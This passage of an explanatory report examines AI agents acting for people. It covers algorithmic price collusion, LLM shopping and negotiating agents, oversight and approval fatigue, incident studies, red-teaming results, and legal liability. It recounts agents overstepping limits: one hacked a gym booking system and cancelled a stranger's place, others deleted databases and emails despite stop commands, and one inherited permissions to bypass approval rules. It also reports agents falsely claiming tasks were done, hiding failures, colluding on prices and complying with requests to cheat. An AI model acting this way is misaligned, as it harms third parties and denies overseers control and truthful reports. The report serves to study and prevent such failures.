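The average gain was 85 per cent in the main experiment, and between 70 and 90 per cent depending on how the agents learned and explored. It fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

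Economists call high prices collusion only when a scheme rewards sellers for keeping prices up and punishes them for cutting. Calvano and colleagues tested for such a scheme by forcing one agent to undercut the other for a single period. The other agent then cut its price too, and both returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. For example, the second agent dropped its price from 1.78 to about 1.54. In over 95 per cent of cases, the undercutting agent lost more in the price war than it had gained by undercutting. When the researchers gave the agents no memory of past prices, which makes punishment impossible, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

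Agents with settings in the middle of the range needed an average of 850,000 periods to learn this, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. A firm could train its agent in a simulation first, but the skill transfers poorly. When the researchers paired each trained agent with one it had not trained with, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. The gain then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

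### Do the agents really punish each other?

Prices may instead be high because the agents have explored too little to discover that undercutting pays. Hadfield and Koh attribute this explanation to Abada and Lambin, who found that forcing agents to explore more pushes prices towards the competitive level. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, which is sustained by rewards and punishments, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms have missed a profitable price cut.

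*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) tested the two explanations on 1,024 pairs of agents trained in the same simulated market. The agents charged the same high prices, and the same price war followed when the researchers forced one agent to cut its price. But the price war also followed when they forced an agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, which a seller defending a cartel has little reason to retaliate against.

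In their most important test, they held one agent's strategy fixed and calculated the most profitable way to play against it. A single price cut followed by a return to normal lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. On average, the cut gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 in the price war. The best possible plan, which took the other agent's reactions into account at every step, raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. So the threat of a price war would deter only an unskilled rival, and prices stayed high because neither agent tried the better plan.

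This is strong evidence against treating the price war as proof of a working punishment scheme, but it has limits. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained agents until their behaviour settled, as in the original study, the available gain fell to 10.4 per cent, though they did this for only five pairs. The two teams also got different results when agents had more prices to choose from. With 100 prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70 per cent, whereas in the newer study prices rose only about a quarter of the way to the monopoly level. The newer study kept the amount of training fixed, which may explain much of the difference. Q-learning can also produce punishment in some cases. The algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) learned, by playing against itself, to punish a deviation for exactly one period.

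Customers pay the same high price under either explanation, but the remedy may differ. If agents have learned to punish, a regulator could look for that rule in each one. If the high price depends on two agents having learned together, a new competitor or a retrained agent would disrupt it, at least until the agents adapted to each other again.

### German petrol stations

Real markets are harder to study because firms rarely reveal what software they use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary of the same title. The software's developers say most stations that adopt it let it run without human intervention.

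The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software by looking for sudden changes in how often each station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the middle of 2017, when the software was being introduced.

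Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins. A station whose neighbour is struggling, for instance, might buy software and raise prices in the same month. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted, since a head office's support for the software shouldn't depend on conditions at one station. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent where all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. (An earlier working paper by Assad gave 9 per cent overall and 28 per cent for pairs of stations, and some reviews still repeat the older figures.)

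A station's margin is only a small part of the price of petrol. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 40 per cent higher margin adds about 3 cents, or 2 per cent, to what drivers pay.

The differences between markets are more informative than the average. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, or in two- and three-station markets where only some stations adopted. If the software only predicted demand better, stations with no competitors should have gained too. A brand-wide policy change at the same time as adoption could distort the estimates, but it would not easily explain why margins rose only where competing stations all adopted.

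Clark and Ershov report that in markets where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The simulated agents reacted to any change, so the stations' response looks more like punishment than theirs did. But an ordinary promise to match competitors' prices would produce the same pattern. The researchers can't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software, which might coordinate them directly, or different programs that learned to avoid price wars.

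Pricing software does not always raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds evidence that prices may be lower when pricing algorithms also bid for advertising. One possible reason is that sellers who avoid outbidding each other for adverts have lower costs to recover.

### Pricing by language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested pricing agents built on language models, which don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn how to set prices. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without instructions to collude, partly because they tried to avoid starting a price war. The researchers also found that seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions could substantially alter how high prices went.

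The competing agents in those experiments were much alike, whereas real firms use different models, data and instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise immediate profit.

| Competing sellers | Price above competitive level |
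|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Different goals and unequal data weakened collusion, but different model sizes had little effect, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) likewise finds that mixing language models leaves the average level of collusion unchanged but affects which seller leads and which one profits. Regulators therefore can't assume that firms will compete just because they buy their models from different companies. The goal each firm gives its agent may matter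 more.

Agents that can talk to each other may collude more openly. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, describes simulated auctions in which agents used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices. Their instructions stressed profit and little else, so the result may apply less to agents also told to obey competition law.

All these results come from simulated markets. Some firms use language models to set real prices. Keppo and colleagues mention Delta Airlines, but they say such uses are too recent to have produced public data at scale. The German evidence is about an earlier kind of software, so it can't confirm what language models would do.

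### When shoppers' agents make the same mistakes

Agents that buy on people's behalf could make markets more competitive. An agent can compare hundreds of sellers in the time a person takes to check three, if the sellers' platforms give it access. But it will sometimes misjudge what its owner wants. Hadfield and Koh distinguish two harms from such mistakes: the owner may get the wrong product, and if many agents err, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

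The second harm disappears if each buyer is small relative to the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose *N* agents each misjudge the value of a heater by a typical amount σ, and the correlation between any two agents' mistakes is ρ. The typical error in their average valuation is then:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

If 10,000 agents each make a typical mistake of £10 and their mistakes are independent, the typical error in their average is 10p. If the correlation between their mistakes is only 0.2, that error is about £4.47, and adding more agents barely reduces it. Adding agents doesn't reduce a bias they all share, such as a preference for one marketplace.

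Agents' mistakes seem unlikely to be independent when millions of shoppers use a handful of models. In the work-schedule experiment by Zhang and colleagues, when models also had to serve a conflicting goal, GLM mostly chose lower incomes than was best for the worker, GPT-mini mostly chose higher ones, and Claude largely kept to the best option. Mistakes may therefore partly cancel out between models, but people who use the same model will tend to share its mistakes.

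In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft released in 2025, agents acting for customers search for businesses, whose own agents reply with offers. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when search worked perfectly, but did worse as the market grew. All the models shared a bias toward accepting the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. In a real market, that would push businesses to spend money on answering quickly instead of improving what they sell. Newer models may have less of this bias.

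Mistakes that agents share can occasionally help the people they buy for. Suppose a monopolist sells a lamp to customers who all value it at £30. If the customers buy for themselves, the monopolist can charge £30 and they gain nothing. If their agents undervalue the lamp and refuse to pay more than £20, the monopolist will charge £20, as long as the lamp costs less than that to make. Each customer then gains £10. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.

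### Finding a partner or an employee

Price is only part of what matters in choosing a flatmate, an employee or a spouse. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which each person has an AI "clone" that searches for a match among everyone else's clones. The clones can search an unlimited population, but they represent their owners imperfectly. When compatibility depends on enough characteristics, even small errors make the clones' match worse than the match a person would get by meeting two people and choosing the better one.

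A simpler calculation suggests why the number of characteristics matters. A clone that gets each characteristic right 95 per cent of the time will get all of them right 77 per cent of the time if there are five, but only 8 per cent if there are 50. Searching a larger population doesn't correct these errors, because the search compares the clones rather than the people they represent.

Liang's result is a reason not to let agents make the final choice, but a weaker reason not to let them draw up a shortlist. If an agent picks ten promising flatmates from 5,000, its owner can still meet them before choosing. However, if everyone uses shortlists, thousands of agents may approach the same few people. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether this congestion would cancel out the benefit of easier search.

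### Easier deals or broken deals?

Agents could also make negotiation much cheaper. Two companies may not bother to bargain over a £50 saving if it takes their staff an afternoon, but their agents could settle it in seconds. But an article in IPS Journal warns that companies will train their agents never to compromise, and that negotiations will break down more often as a result. Hadfield and Koh raise a similar possibility. Economists have long known that you can benefit from sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than you are, and an AI agent's preferences are easier to choose than an employee's.

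Suppose a part costs a seller £60 to make and is worth £100 to a buyer, so a deal creates £40 to share. If both sides use flexible agents, they get £20 each. If one agent is tough and the other flexible, the tough side gets £30 and the other £10. If both are tough, they fail to agree 40 per cent of the time and otherwise split the £40 equally, so each averages £12. Each company does better with a tough agent whatever the other does, so both choose one and average £12 instead of £20.

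Whether this is worse than human negotiation depends on what people's time costs. If human negotiators always reach an equal split but cost each side £5, each company keeps £15, and the tough agents have made things worse. If they cost £10 a side, each company keeps only £10, so the agents do better even though they fail to close two deals in five. The break-even cost is £8 a side. Agents are therefore most useful in small, routine deals, including many that would never have been worth a person's time. In a large contract, the time saved is trivial compared with the loss if talks collapse.

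The breakdown argument also depends on the other side having no one else to deal with. A supplier with five possible customers can walk away from one that refuses to compromise, and a company that bargains this way may get a reputation for it. Toughness works only if the other side believes nobody will overrule the agent. If a manager usually steps in when talks stall, the supplier can wait for her. A company may therefore gain a bargaining advantage by giving up its power to intervene, which is a worrying incentive.

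There is little evidence yet on how often agents cause deals to fail. Hadfield and Koh cite some experiments in which language models bargained roughly as theory predicts, and others in which some models got much better deals than others. Those differences give some support to the worry in IPS Journal that people with better agents will gain at everyone else's expense. In Anthropic's shop, where the agent dealt with real customers, it gave in too easily, and employees kept talking it into discounts.

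## Can people stay in control after handing over authority?

A principal who hands work to an agent usually keeps the right to stop the agent or reverse what it has done. Using that right is harder, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely needs them, and some agents have done irreversible things before anyone could react. Limits built into the software can protect a principal even when nobody is watching, but agents have got past several limits that people believed were in place.

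### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": as an automated system does more of the work, its human operators get less practice and know less about what is happening, so they are least able to take over when it matters most. She was writing about trained operators of automated machinery, long before language models could be given tasks.

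The refund shop could run into the same problem. Suppose the supervisor used to decide every claim and knew what a genuine photo of a broken lamp looked like. Two years after the agent took over the small claims, it starts accepting doctored photos, and the shop asks her to decide those claims again for a week. She is out of practice, and a supervisor hired last year would never have decided a small claim.

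The shop may still be better off with automation. If the agent makes far fewer mistakes than she did, customers benefit even if she is no longer much use as a backup. Bainbridge's argument is about the failures that remain, which tend to be rare and unfamiliar.

### From approval fatigue to lost skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" and support this with other people's research, some of it on agents and much of it on older systems.

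*Approval fatigue* occurs when an agent repeatedly asks for permission, the user nearly always says yes, and the user eventually stops reading the requests. The evidence for this is about agents, but much of it is user complaints and statements by companies such as Anthropic. Researchers had already studied a similar problem in hospitals, where software sends clinicians repeated alerts.

Even an alert supervisor may have too much to read, because an agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and messages to other agents faster than a person can review them. Its stated reasoning also may not reflect what drove its actions. The most relevant study that Mitchell and colleagues cite looked at experienced developers overseeing coding agents. To cope with the volume, the developers took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assuming that code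 was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and are often right, but the finding doesn't show how many mistakes people miss by relying on them.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes it even harder to stay in control. Much of the research on it concerns systems that offer one recommendation at a time. The bias isn't universal, since the bail judges and radiologists discussed earlier often gave an algorithm too little weight. But in the farm experiment, which is closer to work with a modern agent, the analysts mostly went along with the system.

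The evidence on *skill loss* is less directly about agents. People who hand over demanding work get less practice at gathering evidence and doubting conclusions, and beginners may never learn to do either. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. But those people were writing with an assistant, not supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure whether someone can catch a mistake. The argument that supervising agents erodes skill still relies heavily on evidence from older automation.

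Finally, tired supervisors could affect how future agents are trained. Companies train and evaluate models partly on human approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever is short and confident, training may favour agents that write summaries that way, which are harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users already prefer models that flatter them, and that agents in tests have concealed their failures. They present the full feedback loop as a risk, not an observed effect.

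One objection is that people will learn to supervise agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's supervisor has to authorise actions while keeping track of a plan already under way. Anthropic's usage data give the objection some support, since experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than beginners. They are evidently still watching, but nobody knows whether they catch a larger share of its mistakes.

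### Is it enough to be able to step in?

The example of those experienced users also suggests a better reply to Mitchell and colleagues, which is that a supervisor does not need to approve every action if she can intervene when it matters. Dropping most approvals would also remove the main cause of approval fatigue.

To stay in control after handing authority to an agent, a person must notice the problem, have time to act, have a working way to stop the agent, and be able to repair whatever it has already done. If each of these conditions held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66 per cent of the time.

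In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how each one fails. They searched two public databases of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records as of June 2026, by product name, by tag and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the reports behind each one and excluded 255 because the system wasn't an agent, it had caused no actual harm, or the harm was unrelated to how it dealt with people, which left 695 incidents. They also checked 280 of the records that their search had not selected and found that 23 qualified, which suggests that the databases hold roughly 230 more.

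They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could fall under more than one. They classed autonomy as low if a person was involved in each contribution the system made (453 incidents), and high if the system worked alone between points of human involvement (242). This table gives seven of the 12 kinds, with percentages calculated from their counts.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
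|---|---|---|
| System went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| No time to step in | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Attempt to stop it or take over failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| No way to undo or repair the harm | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Old permissions carried over into new activities | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
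| User came to depend on the system | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

All 12 kinds occurred at both levels, but they took different forms. At low autonomy, people usually needed to correct a statement, such as a chatbot's false claim about a journalist. At high autonomy, they more often needed to correct an action. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Another agent began deleting the emails of a director at Meta and continued despite the repeated commands to stop that she sent from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

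Being able to take control doesn't help someone who has stopped paying attention. A Tesla driver who died in 2016 had used the car's Autopilot system regularly for months. He could have taken over at any moment on his last trip, but his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

These incidents show how stepping in can fail, but not how often it does. If someone stops an agent before it does damage, there is usually nothing to report, and Wang and colleagues would have excluded the case anyway. They warn against drawing conclusions from the differences in their counts, because the databases reflect what journalists chose to cover and because most high-autonomy incidents are recent and so involve more capable systems. The gap in "no time to step in" is also partly a matter of definition, since a person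 involved at every step has more chances to object.

Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up its agent, as well as on the model. The examples make this plausible, but testing it would require running the same model on the same task under different set-ups, which is the kind of evaluation they recommend.

### The gym booking

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that a man named Andrew, who works for an AI company, had given an AI agent the chore of booking his gym classes. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and was built with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a person's accounts and tools. It found a flaw in the gym's booking system and booked him into classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

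Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class that week. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, he asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent found that it could cancel other people's places, tried this on the person at the top of the list, and told Andrew he was now third. He asked it to put the person back, but it could not.

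Accounts differ on what he asked the agent. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked it to move him up the list, in which case it followed an instruction in an unacceptable way. If he only asked whether that was possible, the agent acted without being told to. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31.

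Much of the coverage relies on ABC's account of one user's experience. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* adds that neither Anthropic nor the booking software's developer had responded to requests for comment, and suggests that some such stories may serve as marketing. But the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, took the report seriously enough to advise people to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person review and approve their actions.

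Andrew read the agent's message and objected, so approval fatigue doesn't explain this case. By then, the other customer had already lost their place. A rule requiring the agent to ask before changing anyone else's booking would probably have prevented the harm, but it is less clear that Andrew should have thought of that rule himself. Engadget asks whether he was supposed to request a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list".

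In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing went beyond the scope of their assignment and accessed the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). Experts disagree about how significant such incidents are. The security specialist Bruce Schneier told Anadolu, a Turkish news agency, that similar behaviour was appearing in too many places to dismiss as publicity. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, agreed that the agents were pursuing their goals in ways nobody intended, but he cautioned against calling every case "rogue AI" and noted that AI companies benefit when their systems sound powerful.

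### Two weeks of trying to break agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set out to find such failures. They gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, long-term memory, access to a chat server, and freedom to run any command on their own virtual machines. Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5, an open model. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave and found at least ten significant security breaches.

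In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually proposed resetting its whole email account, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. The reset cut off Ash's access to the mailbox, which its owner had struggled to set up. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but the email was still on the provider's server.

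In this case the agent used the approval step, but it asked the wrong person. The owner, who would have to repair the damage, learned of the reset afterwards. The agent's false report would also have led a supervisor who relied on its summaries to believe that the job was done.

The agents tended to protect information only when the request looked suspicious. One agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, then sent the stranger the full email, including the number. Another, Ash, listed 124 emails for someone who had no right to see them. The agents did resist some attacks, for example by refusing to help fake the sender of an email.

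Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that these failures can happen, so their study gives no failure rates. The software was at an early stage, and its scheduling functions often didn't work. The agents also had far broader permissions than a careful company would grant.

The agents used their freedom less than the researchers had expected. They readily asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. But Shapira and colleagues think their agents were unable to recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back. An agent can therefore ask too many questions about routine matters and still fail to ask about an important one.

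### Ways of limiting an agent

A principal who can't count on noticing a problem in time can limit how much damage the agent is able to do. For money, the limit is easy to calculate:

largest loss = the smaller of (spending cap) and (loss per minute × minutes until someone stops the agent)

Suppose fraudsters discover how to fool the refund agent and send it a false £20 claim every minute. If nobody noticed, it would pay out £9,600 in an eight-hour day. A *spending cap* of £2,000 a day on the claims it settles alone would cut the loss by almost four-fifths. The cap would rarely affect normal business, because 85 small claims averaging £20 come to £1,700. But it wouldn't limit harm that costs the agent's owner no money, such as a stranger losing their place on a waiting list.

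*Access limits* cover more kinds of harm, but only if the software enforces them. A founder told Replit's coding agent not to change anything, and it deleted his production database anyway. Wang and colleagues call a prohibition typed into a prompt "a request the agent weighs against others".

Enforced limits can also fail when an agent uses permissions meant for a person or for another task. Amazon required two people to approve certain changes to its systems, but its Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and bypassed the rule. An Amazon cloud service in mainland China was then down for about 13 hours. The agent that deleted a database in nine seconds had used a credential meant for managing web domains, which also allowed deletion. An agent should therefore have its own permissions, and someone should check what they allow.

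*Reversible actions* give a slow supervisor more time. The shop could hold each refund for a day before the money leaves, or keep backups that the agent cannot delete. Someone has to set up these safeguards before the agent acts. When Google's Antigravity agent deleted the contents of a user's drive, its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. Some actions can't be reversed even with a backup, such as disclosing a customer list to an outsider.

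*Agents that stop to ask* return the decision to a person, but may bring back approval fatigue. Asking only about irreversible actions would greatly reduce that risk. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, so an agent would ask about eight actions in every thousand. However, it is difficult for an agent to recognise which actions these are. The gym agent, for example, described its cancellation as a test. A fixed list of actions that always need approval, such as payments, deletions and changes to other people's bookings, relies less on the agent's judgement, but it will miss anything nobody thought to include.

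An organisation can also check its supervisors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, having staff regularly do the work without AI, and rotating them between tasks. Suppose the refund supervisor normally catches 70 per cent of mistakes, and the shop plants 20 in a month. If her attention hasn't changed, she has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 10 or fewer, so a score that low would be a good reason to give her a break or a different task. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse in performance reviews.

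### Matching the limits to the task

Each of these measures takes time or makes the agent less useful, so it makes little sense to apply all of them everywhere. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a framework for deciding how much control a task needs. They define delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as work. Of the 11 task characteristics they list, three bear most directly on supervision: *criticality* (how bad a failure would be), *verifiability* (how easily someone can check the result) and *reversibility*.

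Drafting an email scores well on all three, because the user can read the draft and delete it. Sending it is irreversible, so that needs stricter control. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so it needs either an agent that has earned trust or expensive human checking. Tomašev and colleagues add that for critical tasks, employing a person may be cheaper than using an agent and monitoring it.

They also borrow the idea of *span of control* from management research, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Suppose each agent needs its supervisor's attention 10 per cent of the time, at random. With five agents, at least two will need her at the same time about 8 per cent of the time. With ten agents, that rises to 26 per cent. The true figure could be much higher if one event affects all the agents together, as the San Francisco power cut affected Waymo's cars.

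Another borrowed idea is the *zone of indifference*, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that today's models have a wide one, since they comply with nearly anything their safety training doesn't forbid. When agents pass work to other agents, a small misunderstanding can travel down the chain without any agent questioning it. The researchers want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it.

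The framework is more useful for choosing which tasks to delegate than for predicting how an agent will carry them out. Booking a gym class is low-stakes, easy to check and easy to cancel, so by those criteria Andrew was right to delegate it. But the agent chose an irreversible method, so the limits have to cover individual actions as well as the task as a whole.

The Indian Express reports research suggesting that consumers prefer agents with moderate autonomy, because too little makes an agent less useful and too much reduces their sense of control. Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, speculates that people may come to see an agent as an extension of themselves, and so feel in control even when it is highly autonomous. That feeling could make them less careful about setting limits.

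### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers argue that nobody should build agents at the top of the autonomy scale, and they base much of their case on the failures of supervision. Testers can't list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone must be able to judge its behaviour while it runs. Nobody does this with a fully autonomous agent. The people it harms, like the gym customer, may never have agreed to deal with it. Tomašev and colleagues add that such an agent would have to make moral decisions, which they think current agents are badly equipped to do.

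Opponents of a ban can use some of the same evidence. If human supervisors stop paying attention, keeping them may provide little protection and much false reassurance. The Tesla driver was supposed to supervise his car, while Waymo's cars have no human driver and, by the company's own analysis, have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Low autonomy doesn't guarantee safety either, since all 12 kinds of failure in the incident study also occurred at low autonomy.

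A more ambitious argument against a ban is that better training will eventually make agents reliable enough to need no supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require. They also point out that training based on human approval can't correct mistakes the humans don't notice.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "fully autonomous" means. If it means that no person approves individual actions, it includes Waymo's taxis and the refund agent's handling of small claims, and a ban would be hard to justify. Both work within limits that people have set, and the organisations running them can measure how often they go wrong. Tomašev and colleagues mean an agent that can pursue any sub-goals without checks or permissions, which they would consider only with mechanisms to make it safe. The case for banning this kind of agent is much stronger,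 because it has none of the limits that could make up for an inattentive supervisor. Andrew's agent was closer to this kind than he probably realised, since neither his instructions nor the gym's software stopped it from cancelling a stranger's place.

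## Who is responsible for what a delegated agent does?

Courts have so far treated AI agents as tools, so a person or a company has to answer for what an agent does. Who that is depends largely on who put the agent to work. Some laws also require a human to take part in important decisions, and approving a decision without thinking about it would probably not satisfy most of them. Responsibility also matters before anything goes wrong, because people will ask a machine to do things they wouldn't do themselves.

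### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people to report die rolls. Each participant watched ten rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

In the first experiment, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a 3, report a 3". Others trained the program on one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated, or always six. The rest set a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

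| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules | about 75% |
| By choosing examples | about 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | about 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, one group again reported the rolls themselves, but everyone else could choose whether to delegate. About half of them delegated, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

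Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating feel less bad. Someone who writes the rule "if it is a 3, report a 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine. But vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points among people who wrote rules, a drop the researchers had not expected.

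The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the difference. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. The result held when the researchers renamed the ends of the dial and when they compared the numbers reported. Still, a person who chose the middle may have been compromising between two labels without clearly intending to lie.

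### Agents that rarely refuse

In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked humans for it about as often as they asked machines. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent. Human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests across this task and a later one about tax, although they earned more by obeying.

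Of the 390 instructions written for machines, 55 (14 per cent) asked for full cheating. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would produce about 141 such requests. Human agents would carry out 35 to 56 of them, and models that comply 95 per cent of the time would carry out 134. Replacing human agents with these models would therefore more than double the amount of full cheating, even if the number of requests stayed the same.

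In the tax task, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. The models followed about 60 per cent of instructions to declare nothing, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong than misreporting a die roll. In this task, people did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 83 per cent of their income and a human to declare 85 per cent.

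The researchers also tried adding warnings. The most effective one, placed at the end of the user's instructions, explicitly banned the particular lie. When given only a general reminder about fairness, the three newer models still complied with most requests to cheat on the die rolls. This is a problem for developers because they can't write a separate ban for every task.

The stakes were a few cents and all four models are now old, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about current agents. Delegation also does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made them behave better in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. People use human agents to act selfishly for them too. The same paper describes an older experiment by Hamman and colleagues, in which people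 chose a human agent to divide money for them and tended to pick the agents who would give the least away.

The die-roll results suggest a problem for any law that depends on proving intent. A manager who tells an agent to maximise profit can truthfully say that he never asked it to deceive anyone. A law that holds him responsible for the result, whatever he asked for, avoids this problem.

### An airline and its chatbot

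In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to another page on the website, which explained that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt's claim and later argued that it wasn't liable for information the chatbot had provided.

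In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

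The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to the refund agent. If the agent promised a customer £40 by mistake, the shop could hardly argue that the agent had acted on its own behalf. The shop might have a better defence if it had tested the agent thoroughly, since Moffatt won by showing negligence.

### Laws that require a person

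Lawmakers want a human involved in some important decisions. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing a loan would count, but refusing a £20 refund probably would not. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law permits it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

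In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee confirm whatever the computer produced. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a bank a low score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused her the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

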